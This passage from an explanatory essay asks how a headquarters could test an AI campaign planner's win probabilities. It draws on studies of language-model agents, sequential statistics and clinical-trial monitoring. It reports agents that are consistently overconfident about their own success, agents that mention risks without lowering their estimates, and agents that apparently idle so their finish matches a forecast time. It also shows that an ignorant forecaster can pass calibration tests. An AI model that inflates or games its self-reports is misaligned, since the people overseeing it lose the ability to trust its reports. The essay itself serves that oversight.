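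An attacker of this kind needs to play a great many practice games against its target program. An enemy headquarters would not normally have that access unless it had stolen the planner or could copy it. But humans used the ring attack without such access once someone had published it.

### From games to campaigns

Games give these programs fixed rules, a clear winner, and as many repetitions as computing power allows, but a real military campaign provides none of these. A headquarters would need about 110 completed plans to distinguish a planner whose 80% forecasts are accurate from one whose "80%" really means 70%. That assumes it accepts a 5% chance of wrongly rejecting the accurate planner and a 20% chance of failing to detect the overconfident one. Few armies fight that many campaigns in a century, and the program would change during that time.

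A campaign planner can instead learn from any number of simulated wars, but its win probabilities may then be calibrated to the simulator rather than to real war. Painter and colleagues prove that, given enough trials, their search converges on the best possible value in the model they supply. If real bridges are weaker than the simulated ones, more searching cannot reveal it. Scharre makes the related point that war has no rules and the enemy's possible actions are open-ended.

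A military staff can allow for errors in the simulator by estimating how reliable it is. Suppose a plan succeeds in 80% of simulated runs, and the staff gives a 75% chance that the simulator is roughly right and expects only 40% success if it isn't. The overall chance of success is then 0.75 × 80 + 0.25 × 40, or 70%. The 75% and the 40% are judgements that the planner's search can't supply. A staff that can't defend such estimates should at least treat the 80% as the plan's success rate in the simulator only.

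Wu's training method suggests a more practical check. A finished game gives only one noisy result, so he also trained KataGo to predict the final score and who would own each point on the board. When a game goes wrong, those extra predictions show which area the network misjudged, which the result alone does not. They made its learning noticeably more efficient. A campaign likewise ends in a single victory or defeat, but a committed forecast can also be checked against hundreds of dated results about bridges, convoys and towns, and a staff can score the planner on those within the first week. Good scores would not prove that the win probability was right, because each part of a plan can go as forecast while the planner is wrong about their combined effect, as KataGo was about the ring.

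## Can language-model agents forecast their own success?

KataGo and Stockfish calculate a value for a position as part of choosing a move. An agent built on a large language model, which works through a task by writing commands and reading the results, normally doesn't calculate one. Someone has to ask it for a probability, and it generates the answer as text, as it would for any other question. An AI campaign planner could well be this kind of agent.

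Researchers have asked language-model agents to estimate their chances of success before, during and after hundreds of tasks, mostly in software. The estimates are usually far too high. They distinguish successes from failures somewhat better than chance, but a change in an agent's estimate partway through a task is poor evidence that the attempt is failing.

### Before, during and after a task

Kaddour and colleagues, whose three models often agreed on a wrong prediction, asked for estimates of success at every stage. They used 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a collection of real software problems that need changes to 107 lines of code on average. One agent worked on each task for up to about 15 minutes, and a second agent, built on the same model, estimated the chance that the first would succeed.

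Before the work began, the second agent could read the existing code but not run it. At 25%, 50% and 75% of the steps, it saw the record so far. At the end, it saw the finished change but no test results. The table gives the average estimate at each stage.

| Model | True success rate | Before | At 25% | At 50% | At 75% | After | After, looking for bugs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 70% | 67% | 63% | 47% | 73% | 61% |
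| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 99% | 87% | 80% | 67% | 77% | 62% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 64% | 58% | 37% | 17% | 61% | 47% |

A calibrated forecaster's average estimate would equal the true success rate in every column. Only one figure in the table is too low, and most are too high by 25 points or more. Across all methods, 62% of the estimates for failed tasks were 70% or higher, while only 11% of the estimates for successful tasks were below 30%.

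The usual measure of discrimination is the AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen success received a higher probability than a randomly chosen failure, with ties counting as half. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect sorting scores 1. In the order of the table, the three models scored 0.62, 0.53 and 0.64 before the work and 0.58, 0.51 and 0.55 after it, even though the second agent could see the finished code.

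With as few as 22 successes per model, differences of this size could easily be chance. All three went the same way, but that would happen by chance one time in four. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible-looking solution distracts the agent from how hard the task is. In one case, the task was to support a new dark-mode setting in a web browser. The agent's first estimate was 45%, because the solution depended on an exact name that would be hard to find without outside references. Its estimate rose to 82% when it saw code that looked sensible, but the code failed.

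### When the estimate falls

Estimates made during the work fell between the first and last checkpoints in 71% of GPT's runs and 97% of Opus's. At first, these drops look like a useful warning. A commander who saw a planner's estimated chance of winning fall from 58% to 17% would probably want to stop.

But the estimates dropped almost equally in runs that were going to succeed and runs that were going to fail. The two groups' averages stayed within 5 points of each other throughout. Suppose that, out of 100 runs, 73 failed and Opus's estimate dropped in 97. Even if all three runs without a drop succeeded, 73 of the 97 with a drop would have failed. That is 75%, compared with a failure rate of 73% for all runs. A drop in the planner's own estimate is therefore as uninformative as the fall of the town in the river example.

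A steep fall in a model's estimates was no more a sign of failure than a gentle one. Opus's estimates fell by an average of 46 points in successful runs and 38 in failed ones, so a steep fall was, if anything, weak evidence of success. For the other two models, the size of the fall was not significantly related to the result. Gemini's estimates did become somewhat better at separating successful runs from failed ones, with AUROC rising from 0.49 at the first checkpoint to 0.64 at the second and staying there.

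These trajectories also violate the martingale property, since anyone who had seen a few of Opus's runs could predict that the next estimate would fall by about 20 points. A headquarters could get better-calibrated estimates by correcting for the usual decline, but it still would not know which runs were failing, because successful runs decline in the same way.

Other models' forecasts shift in the opposite direction. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) tested ten models from OpenAI and Anthropic on 499 software tasks, asking for a probability of success after each of up to 70 actions. Every Claude Sonnet model became more overconfident as it worked. Only GPT-4o, the weakest of the ten, became substantially less overconfident. Models that reason at length before answering did no better than the rest.

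The two experiments asked for estimates in different ways, which may explain why their results differ. Barkan and colleagues questioned the agent that was doing the work. Kaddour and colleagues asked a separate agent to judge an unfinished record and to consider signs of confusion, which any unfinished job is likely to contain. If the wording of the question can determine whether the estimate rises or falls, a headquarters should test its own wording on completed runs before it draws conclusions from the trend.

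The Sonnet models' estimates rose faster in runs that succeeded than in runs that failed, so AUROC improved early on. Then the estimates in the failing runs caught up, and AUROC dropped below where it had started. For these models, a quick early rise in the estimate was a better sign of success than a high estimate late in the task.

### Telling the reviewer to look for faults

Kaddour and colleagues also instructed the agent reviewing finished work to look for bugs before estimating the probability of success. In one task, a website needed to return an additional identifier with its search results. An ordinary reviewer saw a tidy one-line change and gave it an 85% chance of success. The reviewer told to look for bugs found that a later step would still leave the identifier out, and it gave the change, which failed, a 25% chance.

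This instruction lowered the average estimate by 12 to 15 points and made each review cost a bit more than twice as much. Lower estimates can be an improvement for two reasons. The reviewer may have found real faults, in which case its estimates should fall further for bad work than for good. Or it may lower every estimate whether the work is good or bad, which helps if the estimates were too high.

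For GPT it was the second. Its estimates fell by 11 points for successes and 12 for failures, and AUROC did not improve. Rescaling the ordinary estimates to match past results worked far better, reducing the average gap between stated probabilities and success rates to 1 point, compared with 30 points under the bug-finding instruction. (A reviewer that answered 35% every time would also do well on that measure.)

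The instruction may have led the other two models to find real faults. Gemini's estimates fell by 5 points for successes and 18 for failures, and Opus's fell by 8 and 16, but neither model's difference between successes and failures was statistically significant. A staff that asks its planner "how could this fail?" should therefore check whether the answers lower the estimates for bad plans more than for good ones, because otherwise subtracting a constant from every estimate would have the same effect.

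Having a different model review the work does not reliably fix overconfidence either. In a small test with 25 tasks, every combination of reviewing model and reviewed model was overconfident. GPT rated its own work 23 points higher than Gemini's, and Gemini also rated GPT's work higher than its own, by 19 points.

### Learning from failure

Barkan and colleagues tested whether models lower their estimates of success after repeated failures. They offered each model nine programming contracts in a row, and the model could see the earlier contracts and their results. It could decline a contract or accept it, earning $1 if it succeeded and losing $1 if it failed. They chose the contracts so that the model could complete half of them. On average, accepting every contract would therefore earn nothing, while accepting only those it could complete would earn 50 cents per contract offered.

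After eight contracts, every model's estimates of its chance of success still averaged above 50%. GPT-4.1 barely changed its estimates and still earned roughly nothing. By the fifth contract, Claude Sonnet 3.5 was accepting only about half the time, and its profits rose. It had become more cautious, but no better at predicting which contracts it could complete.

The models' choices were roughly consistent with the probabilities they stated, so their losses came from bad estimates rather than bad decisions. A planner that decides for itself whether to continue an operation could make the same mistake, acting sensibly on an estimated 75% chance of success when the real chance is 50%.

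### Training an agent on the outcome

Training can change the estimates much more than a few examples do. In *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, Hathidara (2026) trained a small language model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, to output at every step the chance that its whole attempt would succeed. The main experiment used ALFWorld, a text game in which an agent does household chores.

In each round of training, the agent made six attempts at the same task. The final result of an attempt became the label for every step in it, and each stated probability earned a reward of

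1 − (probability − outcome)²

where the outcome is 1 for success and 0 for failure. This is the Brier score turned upside down, so it is a proper scoring rule. The training then made outputs more likely if they earned more than the average for the six attempts. It also rewarded completing the task and, in the various versions, keeping the probabilities away from 0% and 100% or spreading them out.

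After training, the agents still succeeded in roughly 20% of attempts, but their forecasts improved on almost every overall measure. The average gap between stated probabilities and success rates fell from 42 points to between 5 and 12. AUROC over the first three steps rose from 0.69 to between 0.74 and 0.79, depending on the version of the reward. Of the 10% of early steps with the highest probabilities, 56% to 66% came from successful attempts, up from 49% before training.

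Much of the gain in calibration came from learning that success is rare. Failed attempts ran longer than successful ones, so only 5.7% of all steps belonged to an attempt that succeeded. The average stated probability fell from 48% to between 8% and 16%. The Brier score improved from 0.25 to between 0.044 and 0.054, but an agent that answered 5.7% at every step would also have scored 0.054.

Counting steps also predicted the outcome well. In the untrained agent's runs, a rule that gave every later step a lower chance of success scored an AUROC of 0.82 over whole attempts, compared with 0.74 for the agent's own estimates. The rule also beat the trained agents' estimates, though those did add information in the first three steps, where counting doesn't help. A planner's win probability should have to beat a forecast based only on elapsed time before anyone relies on it.

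### Hard tasks and failing attempts

An agent can get a high AUROC without noticing when an attempt is going wrong. For example, an agent might attempt two tasks equally often, succeeding at the first 90% of the time and at the second 10% of the time. If it estimates its chance of success as 90% at every step of the first task and 10% at every step of the second, it is perfectly calibrated and its AUROC is 0.90. But on each task, it gives the same estimate in attempts that fail as in attempts that succeed.

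Hathidara separated the two abilities by comparing different tasks with each other, and then successful and failed attempts at the same task.

| AUROC over the first three steps in ALFWorld | Untrained | Trained (four versions) |
|---|---|---|
| All steps together | 0.69 | 0.74–0.79 |
| Between tasks | 0.83 | 0.85–0.90 |
| Between attempts at the same task | 0.61 | 0.59–0.66 |

The agents had mostly learned which tasks were hard. Much of the improvement in their forecasts was already present at the first step, before the game had responded to anything. They did not get significantly better at telling a failing attempt from a successful one at the same task, but that comparison used only 7 to 13 tasks in each version, so it could have missed a modest gain.

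Someone monitoring a plan needs the second ability. Knowing that river crossings usually fail helps a commander choose between a crossing and a siege, but once the force is on the water, the staff need to know whether this crossing is going worse than a successful one would. A planner that can judge only how hard the task is, and gives a 60% chance of success on day one, will still give 60% on day ten, whatever has happened since. Its win probability would never give a warning, though its forecasts for the town or the enemy reserves might still be useful.

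Training is part of the cause. If all six attempts at a task fail, the reward lowers the estimates for that task at every step, and there is no successful attempt to compare with the failures. Hathidara concludes that the agent needs training that contrasts attempts at the same task. A military simulator could supply such attempts by running one plan hundreds of times from the same starting position, though the agent would then learn what failure looks like in the simulator, which may differ from failure in war.

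The one encouraging exception was TextWorld, a set of text adventures, where training raised the score for comparing attempts at the same task by 0.27 at the first step and by 0.07 over the first three steps. These figures cover only tasks that both the trained and untrained agents sometimes completed. The gain disappeared over whole attempts. Hathidara could not establish that rewarding accurate probabilities caused the early gain, because a control agent trained without that reward did about as well over the first three steps.

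#### Signals inside the model

People with access to a model's internal calculations can use them to predict its success instead of relying on the number it states. In *Do Agents Know When They Succeed?*, Mammen, Joswin and Medicherla (2026) recorded the internal state of three small coding models at the end of each action and averaged it over the attempt. They fitted a simple statistical model to predict success from that average. Its AUROC was between 0.65 and 0.84 across nine combinations of model and task type, compared with 0.45 to 0.70 for predictions based on the probabilities of the words the models produced.

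This is promising, but the method averages over a whole attempt of up to ten turns, so the results show that it can detect failure at the end, not that it can predict it halfway through. Mammen and colleagues also used only one attempt per task, so we can't tell whether the signal reflects a hard task or a failing attempt. *Last Step Matters* (2026), a study of agents doing long research tasks, also distinguishes detecting failure at completion from predicting it earlier, and its subtitle states that "Early Uncertainty Cannot Predict Failure in Long-Horizon Agents".

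### Newer models and longer tasks

All these models have more capable successors, but the newer models are still overconfident. In *OWE-Bench*, Cole, Dimakis and colleagues (2026) gave fourteen recent models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2, engineering tasks with time limits of 4 to 18 hours, such as designing an aircraft or locating a series of earthquakes. The agents could test their work on the cases provided, but their final scores came from hidden cases. A score of 0 meant no improvement on the starting solution, and 100 meant the estimated best attainable result.

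After each run, the researchers showed the model the log and asked it to forecast the hidden score. All fourteen models forecast too high, by 21 points on average. The models also gave ranges that should have contained the score 80% of the time but did so only 55% of the time. In 44% of runs, the score was below the range. Some of the error may come from the choice of tasks, because Cole and colleagues rejected any task that a leading agent already did well.

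The agents' main mistake was to forecast that their work would do nearly as well on new cases as on the ones they had. They forecast a drop of 5.5 points, but the real drop was 18. In two tasks, the hidden cases came from machines or regions that the practice data did not cover, and the agents forecast scores of 75 to 82 but got 24 to 33. A military planner that has tested its plan against a simulated enemy faces much the same problem when it meets a real one.

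In half the runs, the agent mentioned a risk that its work would not carry over to new cases, yet its forecasts were as inflated as those in the other runs. A caveat in a plan therefore does not show that the planner lowered its probability of success to account for it. On two tasks, Cole and colleagues gave agents another hour and told them to keep only changes that tested better on the provided cases. These agents left their work unchanged about seven times as often as agents with a neutral instruction, and scored no higher.

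The forecasts were better for comparing attempts. Each model made eight attempts at every task, and choosing the one with the highest forecast achieved 41% of the improvement over a random choice that a perfect choice would have achieved. Hathidara's training mostly failed to improve this ability to tell a better attempt from a worse one at the same task. But these models could see the log of a finished run, and a commander needs the forecast while there is still time to change the plan.

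### Forecasts of other events

A committed forecast is mostly about events along the way, and researchers have tested agents much less on those. The closest test is *AgentTime* (Ofengenden and Andriushchenko, 2026), which asked GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 how long each of 222 tasks would take them, then timed them in separate runs without a limit. Sol's forecasts were typically wrong by a factor of 3.8, Astra's by 2.9 and Fable's by 2.6.

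Most of the forecasts were too long, so agents can overestimate their chance of success and still underestimate their speed. In a military plan, that error would hide delays, as padding does. If a planner forecasts fifteen days for a march that should take five, a column a week late will still appear ahead of schedule. Sol's forecasts were fairly consistently about three times too long, so a staff with a record of its earlier forecasts could correct much of the error by dividing new ones by three.

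Some agents are much better at keeping to a time than at predicting one. When Ofengenden and Andriushchenko told agents how long to work, Astra typically finished within a factor of 1.2 of the requested time, while Fable typically missed it by a factor of 2.9. In 14 of the 158 Astra runs whose records they could classify, the agent seemed to finish early and then put itself to sleep. Similarly, a military unit that arrives on the forecast day may have delayed its arrival to match the forecast. Forecasts about the enemy, the weather or the state of a bridge are a better test of the planner, because it cannot make them come true.

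Those entries require forecasts about the outside world, where agents have other weaknesses. *FutureSim* (2026) replays real news to agents and lets them revise their predictions as events unfold. GPT-5.5 was the most accurate model, but in 27% of the cases where its final prediction was wrong, it had given the wrong answer a probability of at least 50%. Agents also tended to stay too close to their first predictions. In a headquarters, this would delay any warning that depended on the planner revising its own estimate.

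None of these experiments asked an agent to write a dated list of probabilities for the events in its own plan, carry out the plan and compare the forecasts with what happened. They used software, games, engineering and news, where most tasks took minutes or hours and no opponent was trying to make the agent fail. A war game with a human enemy would be a fairer test. Running the same plan many times would show whether failing runs can be identified before they end, using either the listed events or the planner's changing win probability.

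## How much a half-finished plan reveals

People can recognise a failing plan partway through only if sound and unsound plans would look different by then. In the ten-day plan used earlier to measure deviations, hard fighting in the first five days is equally likely whether or not the plan is sound, so people learn nothing about its soundness until it is half over.

### Information per stage

A likelihood ratio measures how much one result reveals. Before an operation, a staff needs to know how much a whole stage is likely to reveal. Statisticians take the logarithm of the ratio for each possible result, so that evidence from different days can be added up, and then average the logarithms over the results an unsound plan would produce. On a late day in the ten-day plan, an unsound plan has a 60% chance of a setback, with a ratio of 3, and a 40% chance of a quiet day, with a ratio of 0.5.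 Using natural logarithms, the information in that day is

0.6 × log 3 + 0.4 × log 0.5 = 0.38

On an early day both ratios are 1, and the logarithm of 1 is zero, so the information is zero. By the same measure, falling confidence gave almost no information about the outcome for the language-model agents whose confidence fell about equally in successful and failed runs.

An alarm set at 20 needs evidence adding up to log 20, or about 3.0. At 0.38 a day, that takes about eight late days on average, and the plan has only five. Agrawal, Ram and Ramdas (2025), in *On Stopping Times of Power-one Sequential Tests*, prove that no test with the same limit on false alarms can have a shorter average wait than this if the observations are independent and identically distributed.

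The wait grows quickly as an unsound plan's setback rate gets closer to a sound plan's. If an unsound plan had setbacks on 40% of late days instead of 60%, the information would fall to 0.10 a day and the average wait would be at least 29 late days. A plan that is going only a little worse than forecast will usually end before anyone can show that it is.

### Wald's test

The alarm can only prompt a review. It can't show the staff that they can stop worrying. A test that does both dates from the Second World War, when a US Navy captain wanted a rule, fixed in advance, for ending anti-aircraft firing trials early. According to *A Review of Sequential Analysis* (Wojton, Medlin and colleagues, 2020), the statistician Abraham Wald devised one, and the government kept it secret for a time. Wald published it in *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses* (1945).

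Wald's test uses the same running product of likelihood ratios, but with two levels. If the product rises to the upper level, the staff reject the plan as unsound. If it falls to the lower level, they accept it as sound. In between, they keep watching. The levels depend on how often the staff are willing to be wrong in each direction:

upper level = (1 − missed share) / false-alarm share

lower level = missed share / (1 − false-alarm share)

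Suppose they will tolerate rejecting 5% of sound plans and accepting 10% of unsound ones. The upper level is then 18 and the lower level about 0.105. They would reject the plan after three setbacks at the start of the late period, or accept it after four quiet days.

The test would need about six late days on average by Wald's approximate formulas, whether or not the plan was sound. A fixed-length test would need 11 for about the same error rates. Wald and Jacob Wolfowitz proved in 1948 that no other test with the same error rates needs fewer observations on average, as Agrawal and colleagues recount.

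Each tenfold cut in the tolerated rate of false alarms still adds about six late days to the time it takes to catch an unsound plan. The average wait can also mislead a headquarters deciding how much to stockpile, because a force with supplies only for that wait will run out in many of the cases where evidence arrives slowly. Wojton and colleagues quote a US military handbook on reliability testing, which advises planning for the longest time a test may take instead of the time it will probably take.

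They also warn that sequential tests are hard to run when scoring one event takes longer than the gap before the next. Reports from a battlefield are often late or disputed, so the product a staff sees on day eight may describe day six.

### Reports that share a cause

Suppose three divisions each report a setback on day six, and one such report triples the odds that the plan is unsound. If the reports are independent, together they multiply the odds by 27, which raises the chance that the plan is unsound from 10% to 75%. If one storm stopped all three divisions, the reports count as a single setback, which raises the chance only to 25%. The staff therefore has to work out how many separate things went wrong before combining the reports.

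American football gives an idea of how much this matters. *Analytics, have some humility* (Brill, Yurko and Wyner, 2023) fits win-probability models to 229,635 past plays from only 4,101 games, and every play in a game shares the same final result. A simulation in *Exploring the Difficulty of Estimating Win Probability* (2024) found that a dataset of this kind is about as informative as one with half as many plays whose results are independent. With half as many games, it would be only as informative as one with 31% as many independent plays.

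For the same reason, a campaign is a much better test of the plan than of the planner. Suppose a planner gives its plans an 80% chance of success when the right figure is 40%. Its plans then fail 60% of the time instead of 20%. These are the same two percentages as for setbacks on a late day, so a whole campaign gives only as much information about the planner's calibration as one late day gives about the plan, 0.38 nats. Even an error this large would take about eight campaigns to show.

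Scoring the planner's smaller forecasts gives an answer sooner, but those forecasts all come from one model of one enemy. A hundred good scores from one campaign are therefore weaker evidence than a hundred from different wars.

### Asking for an earlier test

The ten-day plan reveals nothing early on because nobody asked for an early indicator that would distinguish a sound plan from an unsound one. Suppose the planner expects the fighting to ease on day six because the enemy will be running out of shells. If that is right, the enemy should already be rationing shells on day three. The staff can replace the general forecast of a setback on day three with a forecast of whether the enemy's guns will still be firing at their full rate.

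Suppose an unsound plan still has a 60% chance that the guns are firing at their full rate on day three, but a sound plan now has a 5% chance instead of 60%. This change raises the information in day three from zero to 1.14, as much as three late days provide. If the guns are still firing at their full rate, the ratio is 60/5, or 12, and the chance that the plan is unsound rises from 10% to 57%. The alarm at 20 now catches 57% of unsound plans by day ten, up from 37%, while false alarms rise only from 1.2% to 1.6%.

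The best milestone is usually a direct check on the assumption that would make the plan fail if it were wrong. This may not be the most dramatic event, or one that a headquarters would normally report. People must also be able to observe it in time, without more effort or risk than they will accept. Counting shells, for example, may mean sending patrols close to the guns.

This only works for failures that somebody has thought of. If the plan is unsound because a road will flood on day seven, the enemy will still ration its shells on day three as forecast, and the staff will wrongly become more confident in the plan. The 5% estimate also has to be roughly right. If the enemy's guns would still be firing at their full rate 30% of the time under a sound plan, the same reading has a ratio of only 2.

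Factory inspectors used a similar principle before Wald. Wojton and colleagues describe a 1929 method based on the idea that a small sample is enough to identify a very good or very bad batch of goods, while a borderline batch needs a larger sample. An early test can reveal a lot if the difference being tested for is large.

### What clinical trials show about early results

Medical researchers have long judged clinical trials before they finish. In a large trial, an independent committee may review the results partway through and recommend stopping because the treatment clearly works, or because the trial is unlikely to show that it does. *Futility Monitoring in Clinical Trials* (Ortega‐Villa, Grieco and colleagues, 2025) explains the usual rules.

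Many trials use O'Brien–Fleming boundaries to decide whether to stop because a treatment works. These require much stronger evidence at early looks than at late ones. The evidence is a z-score, the size of the observed effect divided by its standard error. In a trial with four equally spaced looks, the boundaries are 4.33, 2.96, 2.36 and 2.01. A useless treatment would reach the first by chance less than once in 100,000 trials, but would reach 2.01 at a single look about once in 45. The first boundary is so high that a committee will almost never stop a trial because of a lucky start, and the final boundary is barely higher than it would have been with no early looks.

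The decision to stop a trial for lack of progress often depends on conditional power, the chance that the final result will be statistically significant given the results so far. That chance depends heavily on what the committee assumes about the rest of the trial. In one of Ortega‐Villa and colleagues' examples, the treatment is only slightly ahead halfway through the trial. Conditional power is 36% if the remaining patients respond as the researchers originally hoped, but 1% if the current trend continues.

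Forecasts made partway through can mislead, as they did in a lung cancer trial called LUME-Lung 2. In March 2011, with 48.5% of the planned information collected, the monitoring committee looked at conditional power, the chance that the trial would end with a statistically significant result given the data so far. It was about 10% if the current trend continued, but 62% under the original hypothesis. The committee used the 10% figure and recommended halting enrolment, since the trial's guideline was to consider stopping below 20%. When researchers analysed the data the following year, the drug had a statistically significant benefit, though only just.

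The reversal may have occurred partly because the early look relied on the investigators' judgements of whether a patient's cancer had progressed, while the final analysis used central reviewers. Chance may also have contributed. A later reanalysis calculated conditional power from the investigators' data at seven points during the trial, and it fell below 20% only at the point where the committee had happened to look.

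A trial with a 90% chance of detecting a real benefit will detect it only 69% of the time if researchers look at the data six times and stop whenever conditional power, calculated from the trend so far, is below 20%. If they calculate conditional power from the original hypothesis instead, the chance of detecting the benefit stays above 87% however often they look. Relying on the trend would work even worse for the ten-day plan. Anyone who assumed the last five days would go like the first five would expect a 60% chance of a setback every day, and would conclude that every plan of this kind was failing.

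But assuming that the original hypothesis is right makes a bad plan look more promising than it is. Ortega‐Villa and colleagues describe an alternative called reverse conditional power, which is the probability that a trial would look this bad by now if it were going to barely succeed. It needs no assumption about the true effect. For LUME-Lung 2 it was 19%, far above the suggested stopping threshold of 2.5%. With six looks at the data, a trial using this rule keeps about an 89% chance of detecting a real benefit. This is the closest method in medicine to a deviation trigger, since both measure how surprising the present results would be if the plan were working.

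#### Treatments that hurt before they help

Some medical treatments resemble a planned sacrifice. The STICH trial compared bypass surgery with drugs alone in patients with heart failure. *Role of Coronary Revascularization in Patients with Ischemic Heart Disease* reports that more of the surgical patients died early on of heart disease and related causes, and that the first analysis found no significant difference in the main outcome. *Understanding the role of coronary artery revascularization* reports that after a median of 9.8 years, 58.9% of the surgical patients had died, compared with 66.1% of those given drugs alone. The risk of surgery comes at the start, but its benefit builds over years, so the early deaths were weak evidence of the eventual result.

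Cancer immunotherapy has a milder version of the problem. The treatment takes time to activate the immune system, and according to *A change point-based analysis procedure for improving the success rate of decision-making*, this delay can lead to wrong decisions when results are checked early.

With a forecast made in advance, the STICH researchers would have expected early deaths, but the forecast could not have shown them after one year that the benefit would arrive. A commander whose plan brings its benefits late is in the same position. Forecasting a loss can prevent panic when it happens, but the loss is still not evidence that the plan is working.

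#### When an early result is strong

LUME-Lung 2 supports the view that early results settle little, and so do two trials of aducanumab, a drug for Alzheimer's disease. Its maker, Biogen, ended both trials in March 2019 after an interim analysis predicted they would fail. *Lessons Learned from Approval of Aducanumab for Alzheimer's Disease* recounts that six months later the company said the prediction had been wrong, because patients on the high dose in one of the trials had met the main goal.

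In all these cases, the early results were weak or disappointing. Trials that stop because of strong early results have a better record, at least on whether the treatment helps. Liu and Garrison (2022), in *Overestimation of benefit when clinical trials stop early*, simulated a million trials with known true effects and examined the 47,174 that crossed an O'Brien–Fleming stopping boundary at a single early look. The true reduction in risk was typically about two-thirds of the observed one, but the treatment was harmful in only 0.6% of cases. The overestimates were similar in 91 real trials that had stopped early.

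The overestimate arises because a trial is most likely to cross the boundary when chance has made the effect look larger than it is. A headquarters faces the same problem when an alarm sounds after an unlucky run of days. The staff may be right that the plan is going worse than forecast but exaggerate how much worse. They should therefore be more confident that something is wrong than in their estimate of how much ground or how many men will be lost.

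### A lead of 28–3

Win-probability models in sport estimate each side's chance of winning throughout a game, as an AI planner might during a military operation. In the Super Bowl of February 2017, the Atlanta Falcons led the New England Patriots 28–3 in the third quarter but lost in overtime. With 8:30 left in the third quarter, ESPN's model gave Atlanta a 96.4% chance of winning, according to theScore's *Falcons blew 98 percent odds of winning Super Bowl LI* (2017). With 6:04 left in the quarter and the score unchanged, Pro Football Reference's model gave Atlanta a 99.9% chance, The Atlanta Journal-Constitution reported.

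Two professional models put the chance of a comeback from nearly the same position at about 1 in 28 and 1 in 1,000. That disagreement is more useful than the upset itself, which does not show that either model was wrong, since a league that plays hundreds of games will eventually produce a 1-in-1,000 result. The models had little data to learn from. The Ringer's *The Real Super Bowl Loser?* (2017) points out that a season has only 267 games, and that a team had trailed by 25 points in just 12 of them that year.

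One researcher told The Ringer that he had found 50 games that season in which Pro Football Reference gave a team a 98% chance of winning, and that those teams won only 80% of the time. If his figures were right and the games were a fair sample, the model was badly overconfident. But most games reach 98% for one side before they end, so he must have selected these 50, and the article does not explain how.

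Small differences between choices are even less certain than the probabilities. On its last attempt to keep the ball, a football team can try to advance or kick. Brill and colleagues refitted their model of this decision to 101 resampled versions of the league's history and checked how often the recommendation stayed the same. In one case, advancing seemed to raise the chance of winning by 1.1 points, but kicking came out ahead in 44% of the refitted models. Across five seasons, they were confident in the recommendation for only 48% of such decisions. If a planner gives a 55% chance of success for continuing and 53% for an alternative, a commander should treat the two as equal.

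### What carries over to war

A military headquarters would do well to adopt several habits from the committees that monitor clinical trials. These committees decide in advance when they will review the data and what would make them stop the trial, but they treat these rules as guidelines and still use their judgement. They also distinguish a failing treatment from a failing trial. A trial that has recruited too few patients cannot show whether a drug works, however good the drug is. Similarly, a staff that has lost its reconnaissance can no longer tell whether its plan is working.

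The statistics of clinical trials carry over less well to military campaigns. Trials have hundreds of patients whose outcomes are nearly independent, and a comparison group that shows what would have happened without the treatment. A campaign has neither. Unlike a disease, an enemy can also change its behaviour if it learns the date of the next review.

An alarm for a military plan may need to be easier to set off early than late, which is the reverse of the practice in trials. Trials require the strongest evidence to stop at early looks because continuing usually does little harm and the later data are valuable. They can also enrol more people to make up for a rule that gives up more readily at early looks. In one of Ortega‐Villa and colleagues' comparisons, such a rule needs a trial about 34% larger to have the same chance of detecting a benefit. A commander cannot add days in the same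 way, and stopping often gets harder as a campaign goes on.

### When stopping costs more than finishing

Whether to stop depends on the chance of success and on what stopping would cost. Count only gains and losses still to come, since the dead and the lost ground are the same either way. Stopping is better when

chance of success < (cost of failure − cost of stopping) / (value of success + cost of failure)

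Suppose success earns 100 points and failure loses 100. Withdrawing loses 10 points in the first five days but 60 by day eight, when the force is deep in enemy territory. For simplicity, suppose also that sound plans always succeed and unsound ones always fail.

| Situation | Chance of success | Stop if below |
|---|---|---|
| Day 5, after five setbacks | 90% | 45% |
| Day 8, after three more setbacks | 25% | 20% |
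| Day 3, enemy guns at full rate | 43% | 45% |

On day five the staff could withdraw with few losses but have no reason to. By day eight the alarm set at 20 has gone off and the plan will probably fail, yet carrying on is still slightly better than withdrawing. Once withdrawing would be as damaging as failing, no evidence can justify it. A review can still be worth holding then, because it may lead the commander to send reserves or change the plan, but stopping can no longer save the force.

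A staff should therefore work out beforehand what it would lose by waiting for more evidence. In this example, two late setbacks lower the chance of success only to 50%, so ordinary setbacks could not justify stopping before day eight even if the loss from withdrawing were still 10. The day-three milestone is the only evidence that arrives while that loss is still low.

The value of that milestone depends on how much people trust the planner. If one plan in ten is unsound, withdrawing after a bad reading gains less than half a point per plan on average, because many of the abandoned plans would have succeeded. If half the plans are unsound, it gains about 24 points. An early test is most valuable with a new planner, or with an old one fighting an unfamiliar enemy.

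For the river crossing, the last easy time to change the plan is the evening before the main force enters the water. The staff should ask the planner which readings by that evening would most change its estimate of the chance of success, and send people to get them, even if this delays the crossing by a day. The delay is justified only if the benefit of a better decision outweighs the harm of waiting. If waiting a day lets the enemy bring up another division, it may do more harm than any report could prevent.

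## Can a planner that knows nothing pass the test?

A forecaster with no knowledge at all can pass most natural tests, whatever happens. This is the main result of the theory of expert testing, a branch of economics and statistics about how to tell people who know the odds of future events from people who only claim to. It is also the deepest objection to trusting a planner because its forecasts keep matching events.

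A planner that knows nothing can most easily pass a test that uses a simple trigger. If a headquarters holds a review only after an event that the forecast gave a 5% chance or less, the planner can avoid every review by giving every event a 50% chance. A calibration check would expose that planner if setbacks happened on only 20% of days, but it might not expose one that adjusts its forecasts along the way.

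### Calibration without knowledge

The statistician Philip Dawid proved in 1982 that a forecaster who gives the true probabilities will be calibrated in the long run, as Olszewski and Sandroni recount in *A Nonmanipulable Test* (2009). But calibration is not a good sign of knowledge, because Foster and Vohra proved in *Asymptotic Calibration* (1998) that an ignorant forecaster can also achieve it, on every possible sequence of events, by choosing some forecasts at random.

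The forecaster needs the randomness because an enemy might otherwise work out each forecast in advance, then cause a setback whenever the forecast chance of one was below 50% and allow a quiet day whenever it wasn't. The forecasts would then always be wrong.

*A Proof of Calibration Via Blackwell's Approachability Theorem* (Foster, 1999) gives a rule simple enough to follow by hand. Suppose that each evening the planner forecasts the chance of a setback as either 25% or 75%. The 25% forecasts count as accurate if setbacks followed no more than half of them, and the 75% forecasts count as accurate if setbacks followed at least half of them.

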